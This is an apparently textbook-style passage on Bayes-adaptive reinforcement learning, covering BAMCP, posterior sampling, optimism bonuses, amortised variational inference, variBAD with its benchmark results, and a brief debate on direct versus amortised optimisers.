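1. The agent draws one environment $\theta$ from its current belief. The whole simulation takes place in that environment.
2. Starting at the root, it chooses an action at each node by the rule below and draws the next state from $\theta$.
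3. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it. It then finishes the run with a simple *rollout policy*, down to a depth where discounting makes further rewards negligible.
4. It computes the discounted return that followed each action it took in the tree and averages this into the action's estimated value.

The agent repeats these steps until its time runs out, then takes the action with the highest estimate at the root. The rule in step 2 comes from an earlier search algorithm called UCT. Write $N(h)$ for the number of simulations that have passed through history $h$, $N(h,a)$ for the number that then took action $a$, and $Q(h,a)$ for their average return. The agent picks the action that maximises

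$$Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

The second term favours actions that have been simulated less. With $c = 3$ and 100 simulations at a node, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of about 2.0, and one tried 90 times gets about 0.7. The search therefore keeps trying actions that look bad, but less and less often.

The rollout policy matters most when there are few simulations. Guez and colleagues used one that acts at random half the time and otherwise follows action values learned by Q-learning, which estimates them from the agent's real experience without a model. This steers rollouts towards places where the agent has already found reward.

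### Why one draw at the root is enough

The Bayes-optimal plan depends on what the agent would believe at each later node. BAMCP accounts for these beliefs without updating them inside a simulation. It can do this because the simulations that reach a node are not a random selection of all simulations.

In the two-pull bandit, each simulation draws a success probability $p$ for arm B from the uniform prior. Suppose 1,000 simulations pull B first. About 100 of them have a $p$ above 0.9, and about 95 of these win. About 100 have a $p$ below 0.1, and only about 5 of these win. Roughly 500 simulations reach the node "B won", and of these, about 19 per cent have a $p$ above 0.9 and 1 per cent have a $p$ below 0.1. These proportions match Beta(2,1), the belief the agent would hold after a win. A second pull of B at that node wins about two times in three, which is the win probability under that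 belief.

This works at any depth. If the environments that reach history $h$ follow the correct belief $b_h$, then after action $a$ in state $s$ the ones that continue to $s'$ follow

$$b_{has'}(\theta) \propto b_h(\theta)\, T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)$$

which is Bayes' rule. The tree sorts the environments by the observations they produce, and this sorting does the work of the update.

The argument holds only if action choices inside the tree do not depend on the environment drawn for the current simulation. BAMCP meets this condition because its rule uses only counts and averages from earlier simulations. If the choices could depend on $p$, the search would pull B only when B was the better arm, and its estimates would approach 1.3025, the value for an agent that already knows $p$. Using the mean environment in every simulation would cause the opposite error. B would win half the time at every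 node, even after a win, so the search would estimate no benefit from trying it.

Root sampling greatly reduces the inference an agent has to do. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014) point out in *Better Optimism By Bayes* that, with $K$ simulations of $T$ steps, the agent needs about $K$ samples from its belief instead of about $TK$, and updates the belief only once per real step. For 10,000 simulations of 50 steps, that is 10,000 samples instead of 500,000. In the 2012 work, Guez and colleagues also sampled each environment lazily, drawing the transition probabilities for a state and action only when a simulation needed them. This made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states.

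### What BAMCP's convergence guarantee covers

As the number of simulations grows, BAMCP's value estimate at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small error from cutting off the rollouts. Guez and colleagues prove this using the earlier result that UCT converges in an ordinary MDP. That result carries over to BAMCP because, as shown above, root sampling produces the same distribution of simulated histories as UCT applied to the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

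They also checked the result on a bandit where Gittins indices give the exact answer. The agent chose between a certain reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm, with a discount factor of 0.95. Convergence was slow when the two options were nearly equal in value. For a belief of Beta(17,19), for example, the uncertain arm is worth 10.088 and the certain one 10.084. Slow convergence is harmless in such cases because an agent that chooses the wrong option loses almost nothing.

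The theorem gives no useful bound on how many simulations are enough. Guez and colleagues note that one can build environments in which the best policy lies in a part of the tree that otherwise looks poor, and UCT may not search there for a very long time. The theorem also needs a large enough exploration constant, for example $c > R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, this threshold is 20, but the experiments used $c = 3$.

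### BAMCP's results in 2012 and 2018

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with other Bayesian planners on four standard tasks. Double-Loop has nine states and two loops, of which the better one takes more persistence to find. The two grids have a single rewarding cell opposite the start, and in the maze the agent collects flags. The planners had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step. BFS3 is a descendant of sparse sampling that keeps upper and lower bounds on each node's value. SBOSS merges several sampled environments into one optimistic environment, and BEB gives a bonus for rarely tried actions. The scores are total rewards:

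| Task | Steps | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Loop | 1,000 | 387.6 ± 1.5 | 382.2 ± 1.5 | 371.5 ± 3 | 386 ± 0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1,000 | 72.9 ± 3 | 66 ± 5 | 59.3 ± 4 | 67.5 ± 3 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 2,000 | 32.7 ± 3 | 10.4 ± 2 | 21.8 ± 2 | 10 ± 1 |
| Maze | 20,000 | 965.2 ± 73 | 240.9 ± 46 | 671.3 ± 126 | 184.6 ± 35 |

BAMCP's lead is slight on the two small tasks and large on the other two. The comparison favoured the other algorithms, because Guez and colleagues tuned their parameters separately for each task but did not tune BAMCP's exploration constant. The maze also shows why averaging returns can work better than keeping bounds. BFS3's upper bounds stay too high everywhere until it has expanded the tree to the depth of the solution, even if one of its simulations solves the maze. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation immediately directs more simulations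 along the same path.

A further test used an infinite grid. Each row and column has a hidden parameter, and the chance that a cell holds a reward is the product of its row's and its column's parameters. The agent therefore learns about infinitely many cells by seeing one, and simple counts can't represent its belief. BAMCP could still plan, because it needed approximate inference only at the root of the search tree. Over 200 steps, its rewards rose with planning time, and they were lower when Guez and colleagues gave it a wrong prior, with the row and column parameters swapped.

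Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested BAMCP on versions of Double-Loop with the loops lengthened from 4 states up to 10. With the same exploration constant and 10,000 simulations per decision, its performance fell quickly beyond length 4 and ended no better than a simple Q-learner's. This happened because exploring the other loop is worthwhile only if the agent then goes round it many times. A simulation that moves aimlessly after the discovery never collects that reward, so the search counts the exploration as a loss.

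They found the same weakness in a bandit where the agent received every reward but had to pay 0.5 each time it wanted to see one. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. With 30 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent would certainly pay during the first few, but BAMCP almost never did, despite running 200,000 simulations per decision. Its returns were close to those of random play.

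Schulze and Evans largely fixed this with a variant whose rollout policy learns during the simulation, so it can use what the simulated agent has paid to see. It was close to optimal on bandits with more than 15 pulls. But on a 10-state task of 250 steps it earned 32.9, against 42.9 for a rule that paid the first few times it tried each action. The budget of 200,000 simulations was too small for a tree that deep.

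### Posterior sampling

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper, takes much less computation because it doesn't plan over future beliefs. The agent draws one environment from its belief, works out the best policy for that environment, and follows that policy for a while before drawing again. While the agent is unsure which environment it is in, it draws different ones at different times and so tries different things. As its belief narrows, the draws become more alike and its behaviour changes less.

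In the two-pull bandit, the agent draws a value of $p$ from the uniform prior and pulls B if the value is above 0.55, which happens with probability 0.45. The drawn value has no bearing on whether B actually pays, so B still wins half the time. The first pull is worth

$$0.55 \times 0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.5275$$

If the agent pulled A, its belief is the same as before and the second pull is also worth 0.5275. If it pulled B and won, a draw from Beta(2,1) exceeds 0.55 with probability $1 - 0.55^2 = 0.6975$. The second pull is then worth

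$$0.6975 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3025 \times 0.55 \approx 0.631$$

After a loss, a draw from Beta(1,2) exceeds 0.55 with probability $0.45^2 = 0.2025$, and the second pull is worth

$$0.2025 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.7975 \times 0.55 \approx 0.506$$

The average after pulling B is 0.569, and the total is

$$0.5275 + 0.55 \times 0.5275 + 0.45 \times 0.569 \approx 1.074$$

This is less than the optimal 1.108 and even the 1.10 from always pulling A. The agent tries B at random, not because the information is worth having. It still chooses at random on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Even after B has lost, it pulls B again a fifth of the time.

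With four pulls, however, posterior sampling earns about 2.206, compared with 2.20 for always pulling A. The gap keeps growing with more pulls.

### Regret over the long run

The standard way to measure this is *regret*, the difference between what an agent earns and what it would have earned had it known the environment from the start. Always pulling A costs about 0.101 per pull on average, for ever, so the regret reaches 101 after 1,000 pulls. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that posterior sampling avoids this steady loss in MDPs too. Their agent acts in episodes of $\tau$ steps and draws a new environment at the start of each. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

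$$\tau S \sqrt{A T \log(SAT)}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this grows with the square root of $T$, so the average loss per step falls towards zero.

The proof starts from a simple observation. Given everything the agent has seen, the true environment $M^*$ and the sampled environment $M_k$ have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both on average. If $\mu_k$ is the policy that is optimal for $M_k$, the expected regret in episode $k$ equals

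$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, V^{M_k}_{\mu_k} - V^{M^*}_{\mu_k} \,\big]$$

The unknown optimal policy no longer appears. This leaves the difference between the return the agent expects from its policy in the sampled environment and the average return it gets by following that policy in the real one. A large difference means that the sampled environment differs from the real one in states the agent is about to visit. Visiting those states corrects the agent's belief, so it cannot keep making large mistakes of this kind.

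Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, tightened the bound to the order of $\tau\sqrt{SAT}$, again ignoring logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, this is smaller than $T$ only after about 16,000 steps, even with a constant factor of 1. Before then the bound is uninformative, because no agent can lose more than 1 per step. The bound is also an average over the prior, so it does not rule out slow learning in particular hard environments. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes this limitation and lists later variants that add optimism to obtain worst-case bounds as well.

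A Bayes-optimal agent that plans over all $T$ steps also meets any such bound. The informed agent's average return is fixed, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret. Posterior sampling is attractive because it needs only one sample from the belief and the solution of one ordinary MDP per episode. Osband and colleagues state that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

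### Where posterior sampling goes wrong

Regret bounds describe long-run performance, but early performance matters when an agent has a discount factor or a short horizon. Guez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor that has a reward at one end. The agent starts in the middle, $x$ steps from either end, and does not know which end has the reward. If it draws a new environment at every step, it moves left or right at random each time and takes about $x^2$ steps to reach an end. For $x = 10$, that is 100 steps, compared with 10 if it walks straight to one end.

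Following each sampled policy for a whole episode stops the dithering but does not fix the underlying problem. Suppose an agent starts one step from the left end of a very long corridor, and the reward is equally likely to be at either end. The agent should check the left end first, but posterior sampling sends it toward the far end half the time, so it earns about half the optimal discounted return.

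The losses can be larger when mistakes are heavily penalised. Guez and colleagues built a task from a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes. An agent sees one mushroom at a time and can eat it or ignore it. Eating an edible mushroom gains 5 points, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring a mushroom scores nothing. Just over half are edible, so eating at random loses about 4.6 points per mushroom on average. BAMCP and posterior sampling used the same statistical model, which did not match how the data were generated. Over 150 steps, BAMCP achieved a positive discounted return even with no labelled examples. Posterior sampling did worse, and still did worse when both agents started with 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms.

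A related artificial task shows how this can happen. The agent can try any of three options or skip to the next task. Each option's reward is equally likely to be 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, an average of −0.8. If past tasks reveal nothing about the present one, the agent should skip. But a single sampled environment has at least one option with a positive reward 78 per cent of the time, and posterior sampling then picks the best option as though its sampled reward were real.

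The same gap appears when an agent must accept a penalty to observe its rewards. In the bandit of Schulze and Evans, an agent that treats its sampled environment as the truth acts as if it already knows each arm's reward, so it never chooses to observe one and therefore never learns.

### Optimism bonuses

Another shortcut is to add a bonus to the reward of every action the agent knows little about, then solve the resulting MDP as if it were known. When the bonus leads the agent to try an action, the agent either gets the high reward it expected or learns that the action is worse than it seemed. BEB, for example, uses the average environment under the belief and adds $\beta/(1+n)$ to the reward of each action, where $n$ is the number of times the action has been tried plus its count in the prior, so the bonus shrinks with each try.

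In the two-pull bandit, the uniform prior gives B a count of 2, so B's first pull scores $0.5 + \beta/3$ against 0.55 for A. Any $\beta$ between about 0.15 and 0.87 makes the agent follow the Bayes-optimal plan, which is to try B first, keep it after a win and switch to A after a loss. But the bonus depends only on the count, not on how many pulls remain. With $\beta = 0.5$ and one pull left, the agent still tries B, even though it can no longer use what it learns.

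BEB showed this sensitivity in the 2012 comparison, where it needed a different $\beta$ for each task to do its best. It came close to BAMCP on Double-Loop, but its best score in the maze was less than a fifth of BAMCP's. Guez and colleagues add that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. For example, an agent that believes rewards lie along certain rows has no natural way to encode this belief in a bonus that depends on visit counts.

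Osband and colleagues raise a different objection to optimistic methods with regret bounds, which is that finding the best policy across all plausible environments can be intractable. UCRL2, a well-known example, avoids this by setting a separate range of plausible values for each state and action. It then assumes that every estimate is wrong in the agent's favour at once, which is far more optimistic than the data justify. In their simulations, posterior sampling did considerably better than UCRL2.

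### The cost of each decision

Posterior sampling and bonuses take little computation because they solve one MDP at a time, whereas a search over beliefs must run simulations at every step. At 1.5 seconds per step, a single 20,000-step run of the maze takes over eight hours of planning. In the task with three options, Guez and colleagues ran 60,000 simulations per step for 120 steps, or 7.2 million in all. Richer priors add to the computation, because drawing each sample may itself require a long approximate calculation.

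The agent can reuse some of this work within a task. It keeps its belief, and BAMCP also keeps the action values that guide its rollouts. When a new task begins, the belief returns to the prior, and the old action values describe the previous environment. The agent has learned nothing from its simulations about how to plan from that prior. If it faced a thousand mazes drawn from the same prior, it would start each one with the same belief and search again for the same first move.

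## Replacing computation at each decision with a trained network

A designer who expects an agent to face a thousand mazes drawn from the same prior can do most of the planning before the first one. The simplest way to store the results is in a table, like the table of Gittins indices for bandits. Most problems have too many possible beliefs for a table, though, so the agent will keep reaching beliefs that the table doesn't cover. A neural network trained on a sample of problems can produce approximate answers to new ones from the same distribution, using the same small amount of computation each time.

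Replacing computation at each decision with a trained network is called *amortisation*. Accountants amortise the price of a machine by spreading it over the years of its use. In the same way, the computation used to train the network is spread over all the decisions it later makes. *Direct optimisation* instead computes a new solution for each problem, as BAMCP does for each move.

### Amortised inference

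The idea developed in work on probabilistic inference. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do computation upfront so they can answer a wide range of later queries quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people do something similar. Most inference algorithms don't store earlier work, so answering the same question twice takes twice the computation. People seem to reuse what they have worked out. For example, someone who has struggled to make out a dalmatian in a blotchy picture recognises it instantly the next time.

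Gershman and Goodman tested the idea on 146 people with a puzzle about military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 otherwise. The easy question is about a middle-ranking officer, given what his two subordinates did. The harder one is about the general, given what the same two subordinates and another middle-ranking officer did.

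Computing the easy answer is a step towards computing the harder one. For example, if both subordinates defected, the officer above them has defected with probability 0.845, and this probability contains all the information their behaviour gives about the general. If the other middle-ranking officer defected too, the probability that the general defected is 0.80.

Participants who answered the easy question first gave answers to the harder one that correlated with what their earlier answer implied ($r = 0.28$). The correlation was not significant among those who answered the easy question last. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster, relative to a control question with the same structure, when the easy one came first. A correlation of 0.28 is weak, and the data don't establish which inference algorithm people use. The experiments also concern plain caching,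 which helps only when part of a new question exactly repeats an old one.

A network can extend the reuse to questions that are merely similar. The standard example is the variational autoencoder, from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Suppose each data point $x$ has a hidden cause $z$. The posterior $p(z \mid x)$ is $p(x,z)/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ can be as hard to compute as the denominator in an agent's belief update. *Variational inference* avoids this by choosing a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and looking for the member $q$ that is closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q - \log p$ under $q$, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For any $q$,

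$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the expectation is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Because the left-hand side does not depend on $q$, changing $q$ to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount, and this does not require computing $p(x)$.

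Direct optimisation gives each of the $n$ data points its own parameters $\omega_i$, for a Gaussian a mean and a variance, and solves $n$ separate problems:

$$\omega_i^* = \arg\max_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\omega(z)}\big[\log p(x_i,z) - \log q_\omega(z)\big], \qquad i = 1,\dots,n$$

Amortised inference trains one function with parameters $\phi$, usually a neural network, that takes any $x$ and outputs the mean and variance for it:

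$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x_i)}\big[\log p(x_i,z) - \log q_\phi(z \mid x_i)\big]$$

*A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes amortisation as optimising a single global parameter vector instead of $n$ separate ones.

The posterior has an exact form when $z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x$ is $z$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. It is then a Gaussian with mean $x/2$ and variance 1/2. If $x = 2$ and the first guess for $q$ is the prior, the lower bound is −3.42 and $\log p(x)$ is −2.27, so the divergence is 1.15. A direct optimiser adjusts the mean towards 1 and the variance towards 1/2 until the divergence disappears, then starts again for the next data point. A network only has to learn to output half its input as the mean and 1/2 as the variance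 to give the exact posterior for every data point.

Shared parameters are not always flexible enough for this. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) explains that amortisation moves the maximisation outside the average over data points, so the result can't exceed the average of the separate maxima. The difference is the *amortisation gap*. In the Gaussian example, the best output for a network that ignored $x$ would be mean 0 and variance 1/2 every time, and its bound would fall short by 0.5 on average. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) shows that amortisation can close the gap in a class called simple hierarchical models, which includes the Gaussian example.

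A variational autoencoder also learns the model $p$. One network, the *encoder*, outputs $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, and another, the *decoder*, predicts $x$ from a value of $z$. Training adjusts both networks to raise the same lower bound.

### From beliefs to actions

An agent in an unknown environment has to work out what to believe and what to do, and a designer can amortise either computation or both.

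| What the designer amortises | Input to the network | Output | Work left at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | History | Approximate belief | Planning |
| Value | State and exact belief | Expected return | Belief update and a short search |
| Policy | State and exact belief | Action | Belief update |
| Belief and policy | State and history | Action | None beyond running the network |

With a Dirichlet prior, updating the belief takes so little computation that amortising it is hardly worthwhile. Inference was slow in the infinite grid on which Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP, so a network that outputs a belief would help there even if the agent still searched for its actions.

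The two-pull bandit shows what a policy network has to learn. Suppose arm A gives a reward with any known probability $q$, instead of 0.55. For $q$ between 1/3 and 2/3, starting with B has an expected total reward of $5/6 + q/2$, and pulling A twice has $2q$. These are equal at $q = 5/9$, so the agent should start with B below 5/9 and A above it. The same rule holds outside that range. An agent that searches has to rebuild the whole tree for each new $q$. A trained policy only needs this threshold and two more for the second pull. If B has just given a reward, the agent should pull it again when $q$ is below 2/3, and if it hasn't, only when $q$ is below 1/3.

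Let $Q^*(s,b,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ and then acting Bayes-optimally. A direct optimiser tries to compute

$$a^*(s,b) = \arg\max_a\, Q^*(s,b,a)$$

each time it acts. An amortised one has a policy $\pi_\psi$ whose parameters $\psi$ come from

$$\psi^* = \arg\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; M, \pi_\psi\Big]\Big]$$

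where $p(M)$ is the distribution of training environments. No belief appears in this objective. A policy that adapts to its history earns more on average, though, and training across environments in this way targets the Bayes-optimal policy for $p(M)$.

The designer could instead run a slow search on many example problems and train the network to reproduce its choices. This turns planning into ordinary supervised learning, but the designer has to run all the searches first, and the network can at best match the search it copies. Training on rewards needs no solved examples, but rewards are a noisy signal because a good action can have a bad outcome, and the policy only gets feedback on the actions it tries.

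### When training pays for itself

Training is worth its cost only if the agent makes enough decisions. If $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training, and $c_{\text{search}}$ and $c_{\text{net}}$ are the costs of one decision by search and by network, the break-even number of decisions is

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{search}} - c_{\text{net}}}$$

Suppose training takes 100 hours (360,000 seconds) on one computer. On the same computer, a search takes 1.5 seconds per decision and the network takes 0.005 seconds. The network saves 1.495 seconds per decision, so it makes up for its training time after $360{,}000/1.495$, or about 241,000, decisions. The agent reaches this break-even point during its thirteenth task if each task lasts 20,000 steps, but needs more than 1,200 tasks if each lasts 200 steps. A faster search, taking 0.25 seconds per decision, would delay the break-even point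 to about 1.47 million decisions.

The formula assumes that both methods choose equally well. If the network's choices are slightly worse, and the designer values the reward lost per decision as much as half a second of computing, subtracting this loss from the denominator raises $N$ to about 362,000. Training would never be worthwhile if the loss were worth 1.5 seconds or more, or if the tasks changed so much that the designer had to train a new network after every 100,000 decisions.

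A robot that has to respond within a fiftieth of a second can't wait 1.5 seconds for a search, so its designer may train a network even for a handful of tasks. The calculation also applies to single stored answers. Gershman and Goodman point out that storing a complex inference saves more computation than storing a simple one but takes more memory, and that storing common inferences is more worthwhile than storing rare ones.

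### VariBAD

VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning, amortises both the belief and the policy but keeps them in separate networks. Zintgraf and colleagues presented it in 2020 and published an extended version in 2021. The designer needs a distribution of related environments to train on, but does not have to label them or write down a prior.

VariBAD replaces hundreds of unknown transition probabilities with a short vector $m$, which contains five numbers in most of the experiments. It assumes that all the environments share one transition function $T(s' \mid s,a;m)$ and one reward function $R(r \mid s,a,s';m)$, and differ only in $m$. The numbers have no preset meanings, and training determines what they encode.

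The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes the history one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. After each step it outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over $m$. This Gaussian, $q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, is the approximate belief after the history $\tau_{:t}$. The decoders take a sample of $m$ and predict rewards and transitions. For each time step $t$, encoder and decoders train on the objective

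$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q_\phi(m \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

where $H^+$ is the planning horizon. The expectation rewards accurate predictions. Given the actions, its contents expand to

$$\log p_\theta(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_{i=0}^{H^+-1}\Big[\log p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,m) + \log p_\theta(r_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},m)\Big]$$

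The sum runs over the whole trajectory, although the encoder has received only the part up to $t$. Training can include the later steps because they have already been recorded. To score well, the belief must contain information about places the agent has not yet visited.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested this choice in their grid with the hidden goal. When they trained the decoder on the past alone, it predicted no reward in any cell until the agent had found the goal. Every cell visited so far had been empty, and training never penalised predicting that unvisited cells were empty too. When they trained it on the future alone, it gave sensible predictions for unvisited cells but sometimes predicted rewards in cells the agent had already found empty. Only training on the full trajectory gave accurate predictions for both visited and unvisited cells.

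The divergence term keeps each new belief close to the previous one unless the latest observation justifies a change. This loosely resembles Bayes' rule, in which the old belief is the prior for the new one. An exact update would combine the old belief with only the latest observation, whereas here the prediction term covers the whole trajectory at every update. Without the divergence term, the belief's variance collapsed to zero, so it no longer expressed any uncertainty. When the researchers instead used a fixed prior at every step, the variance rose after the agent had found the goal, when it should have vanished.

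The policy $\pi_\psi$ takes the current state together with the mean and variance from the encoder, so it can act differently when the agent is uncertain. The full objective adds the expected return $J$ to the lower bounds:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\Big[J(\psi,\phi) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H^+} \text{ELBO}_t(\phi,\theta)\Big]$$

In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues alternated between optimising the two parts and did not let the reward signal alter the encoder. Letting it do so slowed training, and it improved results slightly on one task and worsened them on another. The main experiments also simplified the method by using a decoder for rewards only, even on a task in which the transitions varied. On the grid task, they multiplied the divergence term by 0.01, so the objective was no longer a strict lower bound.

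After training, the agent doesn't need the decoders. At each step it runs the encoder and the policy once, with fixed weights and no search.

### VariBAD's results

On a 5 × 5 grid, the agent received a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Zintgraf and colleagues trained 20 agents from different random starting weights to maximise their return over four episodes of 15 steps. On average, variBAD matched an agent that knew where the goal was from the third episode onwards, one episode later than the exact Bayes-optimal policy, while posterior sampling needed six episodes.

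Four of the 20 agents learned the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. The others came very close, but the cells they left unsearched in the first episode did not all lie on one short path in the second. RL², another method, trains a single recurrent network on rewards, with no decoder and no explicit belief. It also came close but never found the exact optimum. Its performance fell after the fourth episode, the last one covered by its training, while variBAD's belief did not change once the agent had found the goal.

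Zintgraf and colleagues then compared variBAD with other methods on six simulated robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD earned more reward than RL² on five tasks and about the same on the sixth. PEARL, a method akin to posterior sampling, performed well only from the third episode, because it can spend a whole episode running in the wrong direction. These tasks need little exploration, though. In three of them the agent only has to learn whether to run forwards or backwards, which it can tell from the rewards within a few steps. Training on one of them took roughly 48 hours for variBAD, 60 for RL² and 24 for PEARL.

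The 2021 version added Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. The agent trains on one kind of task at a time and has to find an unknown target position in each new instance. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Measured in episode | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 |
| RL² | 10 | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| PEARL | 10 | 38 | 71 | 28 |
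| MAML | 10 | 48 | 74 | 12 |

Unlike the others, MAML adapts by changing its weights in each new task. The figures for the three rival methods came from an earlier publication, so differences in implementation may account for part of variBAD's lead. The average of 29 per cent comes from 20 training runs, in which six agents learned to pick and place and the other 14 learned nothing. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that those 14 explored too little during training to discover that the task was possible.

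*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) presents a later variant called CRAFT. It replaces the recurrent encoder with a transformer, a network that can draw on every earlier step directly, and infers the task from states and rewards alone, without the actions. The researchers argue that a robot's movements usually show up in the states that follow. Leaving out the actions would fail in a bandit, where the state never changes and the rewards don't show which arm is better without a record of which arm produced them.

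CRAFT was tested on ten Meta-World tasks at once, and on five further tasks absent from training. SDVT is an earlier extension of variBAD that also trains the policy on made-up mixtures of tasks.

| Method | Success on ten training tasks | Success on five unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 69% | 19% |
| SDVT | 66% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% |

CRAFT clearly improved on variBAD, but its lead over SDVT on the training tasks was small compared with the variation between runs, and SDVT did better on unseen tasks. VariBAD did worse when trained on a broader range of tasks. It succeeded on 49 per cent of reaching tasks and 15 per cent of pushing tasks in this study, compared with 100 per cent on both in an earlier study that trained it on each separately, although the two studies used different setups.

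### Direct and amortised optimisers

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applies the distinction to whole agents. In his terms, a direct optimiser searches for the best action when it has to act, and his main examples are AIXI and Monte-Carlo tree search. An amortised optimiser evaluates a function fixed during training. Rewards change the network's weights during training but play no part when the agent acts.

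Developers can improve a language model's answers through training or through extra computation at each question. They can use reinforcement learning to train it to write answers that score well on some measure of quality, after which one attempt is usually good. Or they can leave the model as it is, generate a hundred answers to each question, and keep the one with the highest score.

Millidge infers that direct and amortised optimisers behave differently in new situations. A direct optimiser can choose an action it has never taken before if its search finds that the action would score well, and more computation lets it search further. An amortised optimiser can only extend the patterns in its training data, and its success depends on how well its network generalises. For example, a policy network might learn the 5/9 threshold from bandits with a uniform prior. If arm B's success probability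 instead follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, the right threshold is 8/15, or about 0.533. A search given the new prior finds this immediately, but the network keeps using 5/9 because the old prior is built into its weights.

He also expects amortised systems to need far more data. A chess program that searches can play well given only the rules and enough computing time, while a purely amortised player would have to learn from millions of games. But he expects amortised systems' abilities to grow predictably with data and network size, which would make sudden jumps less likely. This matters to him for AI safety, as does developers' ability to shape an amortised system's behaviour through its training data as well as its objective. The safety of a powerful direct optimiser depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right. He thinks the most capable systems will probably combine the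 two approaches.

Critics accept that the distinction is useful but doubt that it divides systems cleanly. Many systems combine trained networks with computation at each decision. A network trained by Q-learning outputs a value for each action, and the agent then picks the action with the largest value, which is a very short search over learned values. MuZero, a game-playing program, runs a full tree search in which trained networks supply the model and the evaluations. There are also intermediate cases in inference. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) aimed to narrow the amortisation gap with a trained network that revises its estimate over several steps instead of producing it in one.

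Another objection, from Millidge, is that with unlimited computation a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would only reproduce the distribution of solutions in its training data. This is a fair description of a network that imitates a fixed set of examples. But a policy trained on rewards is not limited to imitating examples, and developers can use extra computation to generate more experience for it. With enough training and a large enough network, such a policy would approach the Bayes-optimal behaviour that an exhaustive search would find for the environments it trained on, though the two would still differ in how they behave in other environments.

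His claim about predictability is also weaker for data unlike the training data. Developers can measure how errors shrink with scale on similar data, but they can't tell from this how the network will behave on unfamiliar data. Amortisation also doesn't make a system harmless, since a network can learn harmful behaviour from its data as readily as any other behaviour.

One reply is that training may produce a network that itself searches. If looking ahead is the best way to choose well on the training tasks, training could favour weights that make the network do something like a search whenever it runs. Millidge himself raises this possibility. He suspects that a single pass through a network of fixed depth leaves little room for search, but says he is quite uncertain, and notes that a model can compute for much longer if it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Some of his critics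 think even a single pass could do more search than he thinks. Good choices on the training tasks can't show whether a network searches, because one that has stored enough answers could take exactly the same actions as one that works them out.

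## Why training across many tasks leads towards Bayes-optimal behaviour

A policy's average return over the training tasks equals its value in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, so the policy with the highest average return is Bayes-optimal for the distribution of those tasks. This holds even though the designer trains the policy on rewards, without giving it a prior or a rule for updating beliefs.

### Two ways of computing the same average

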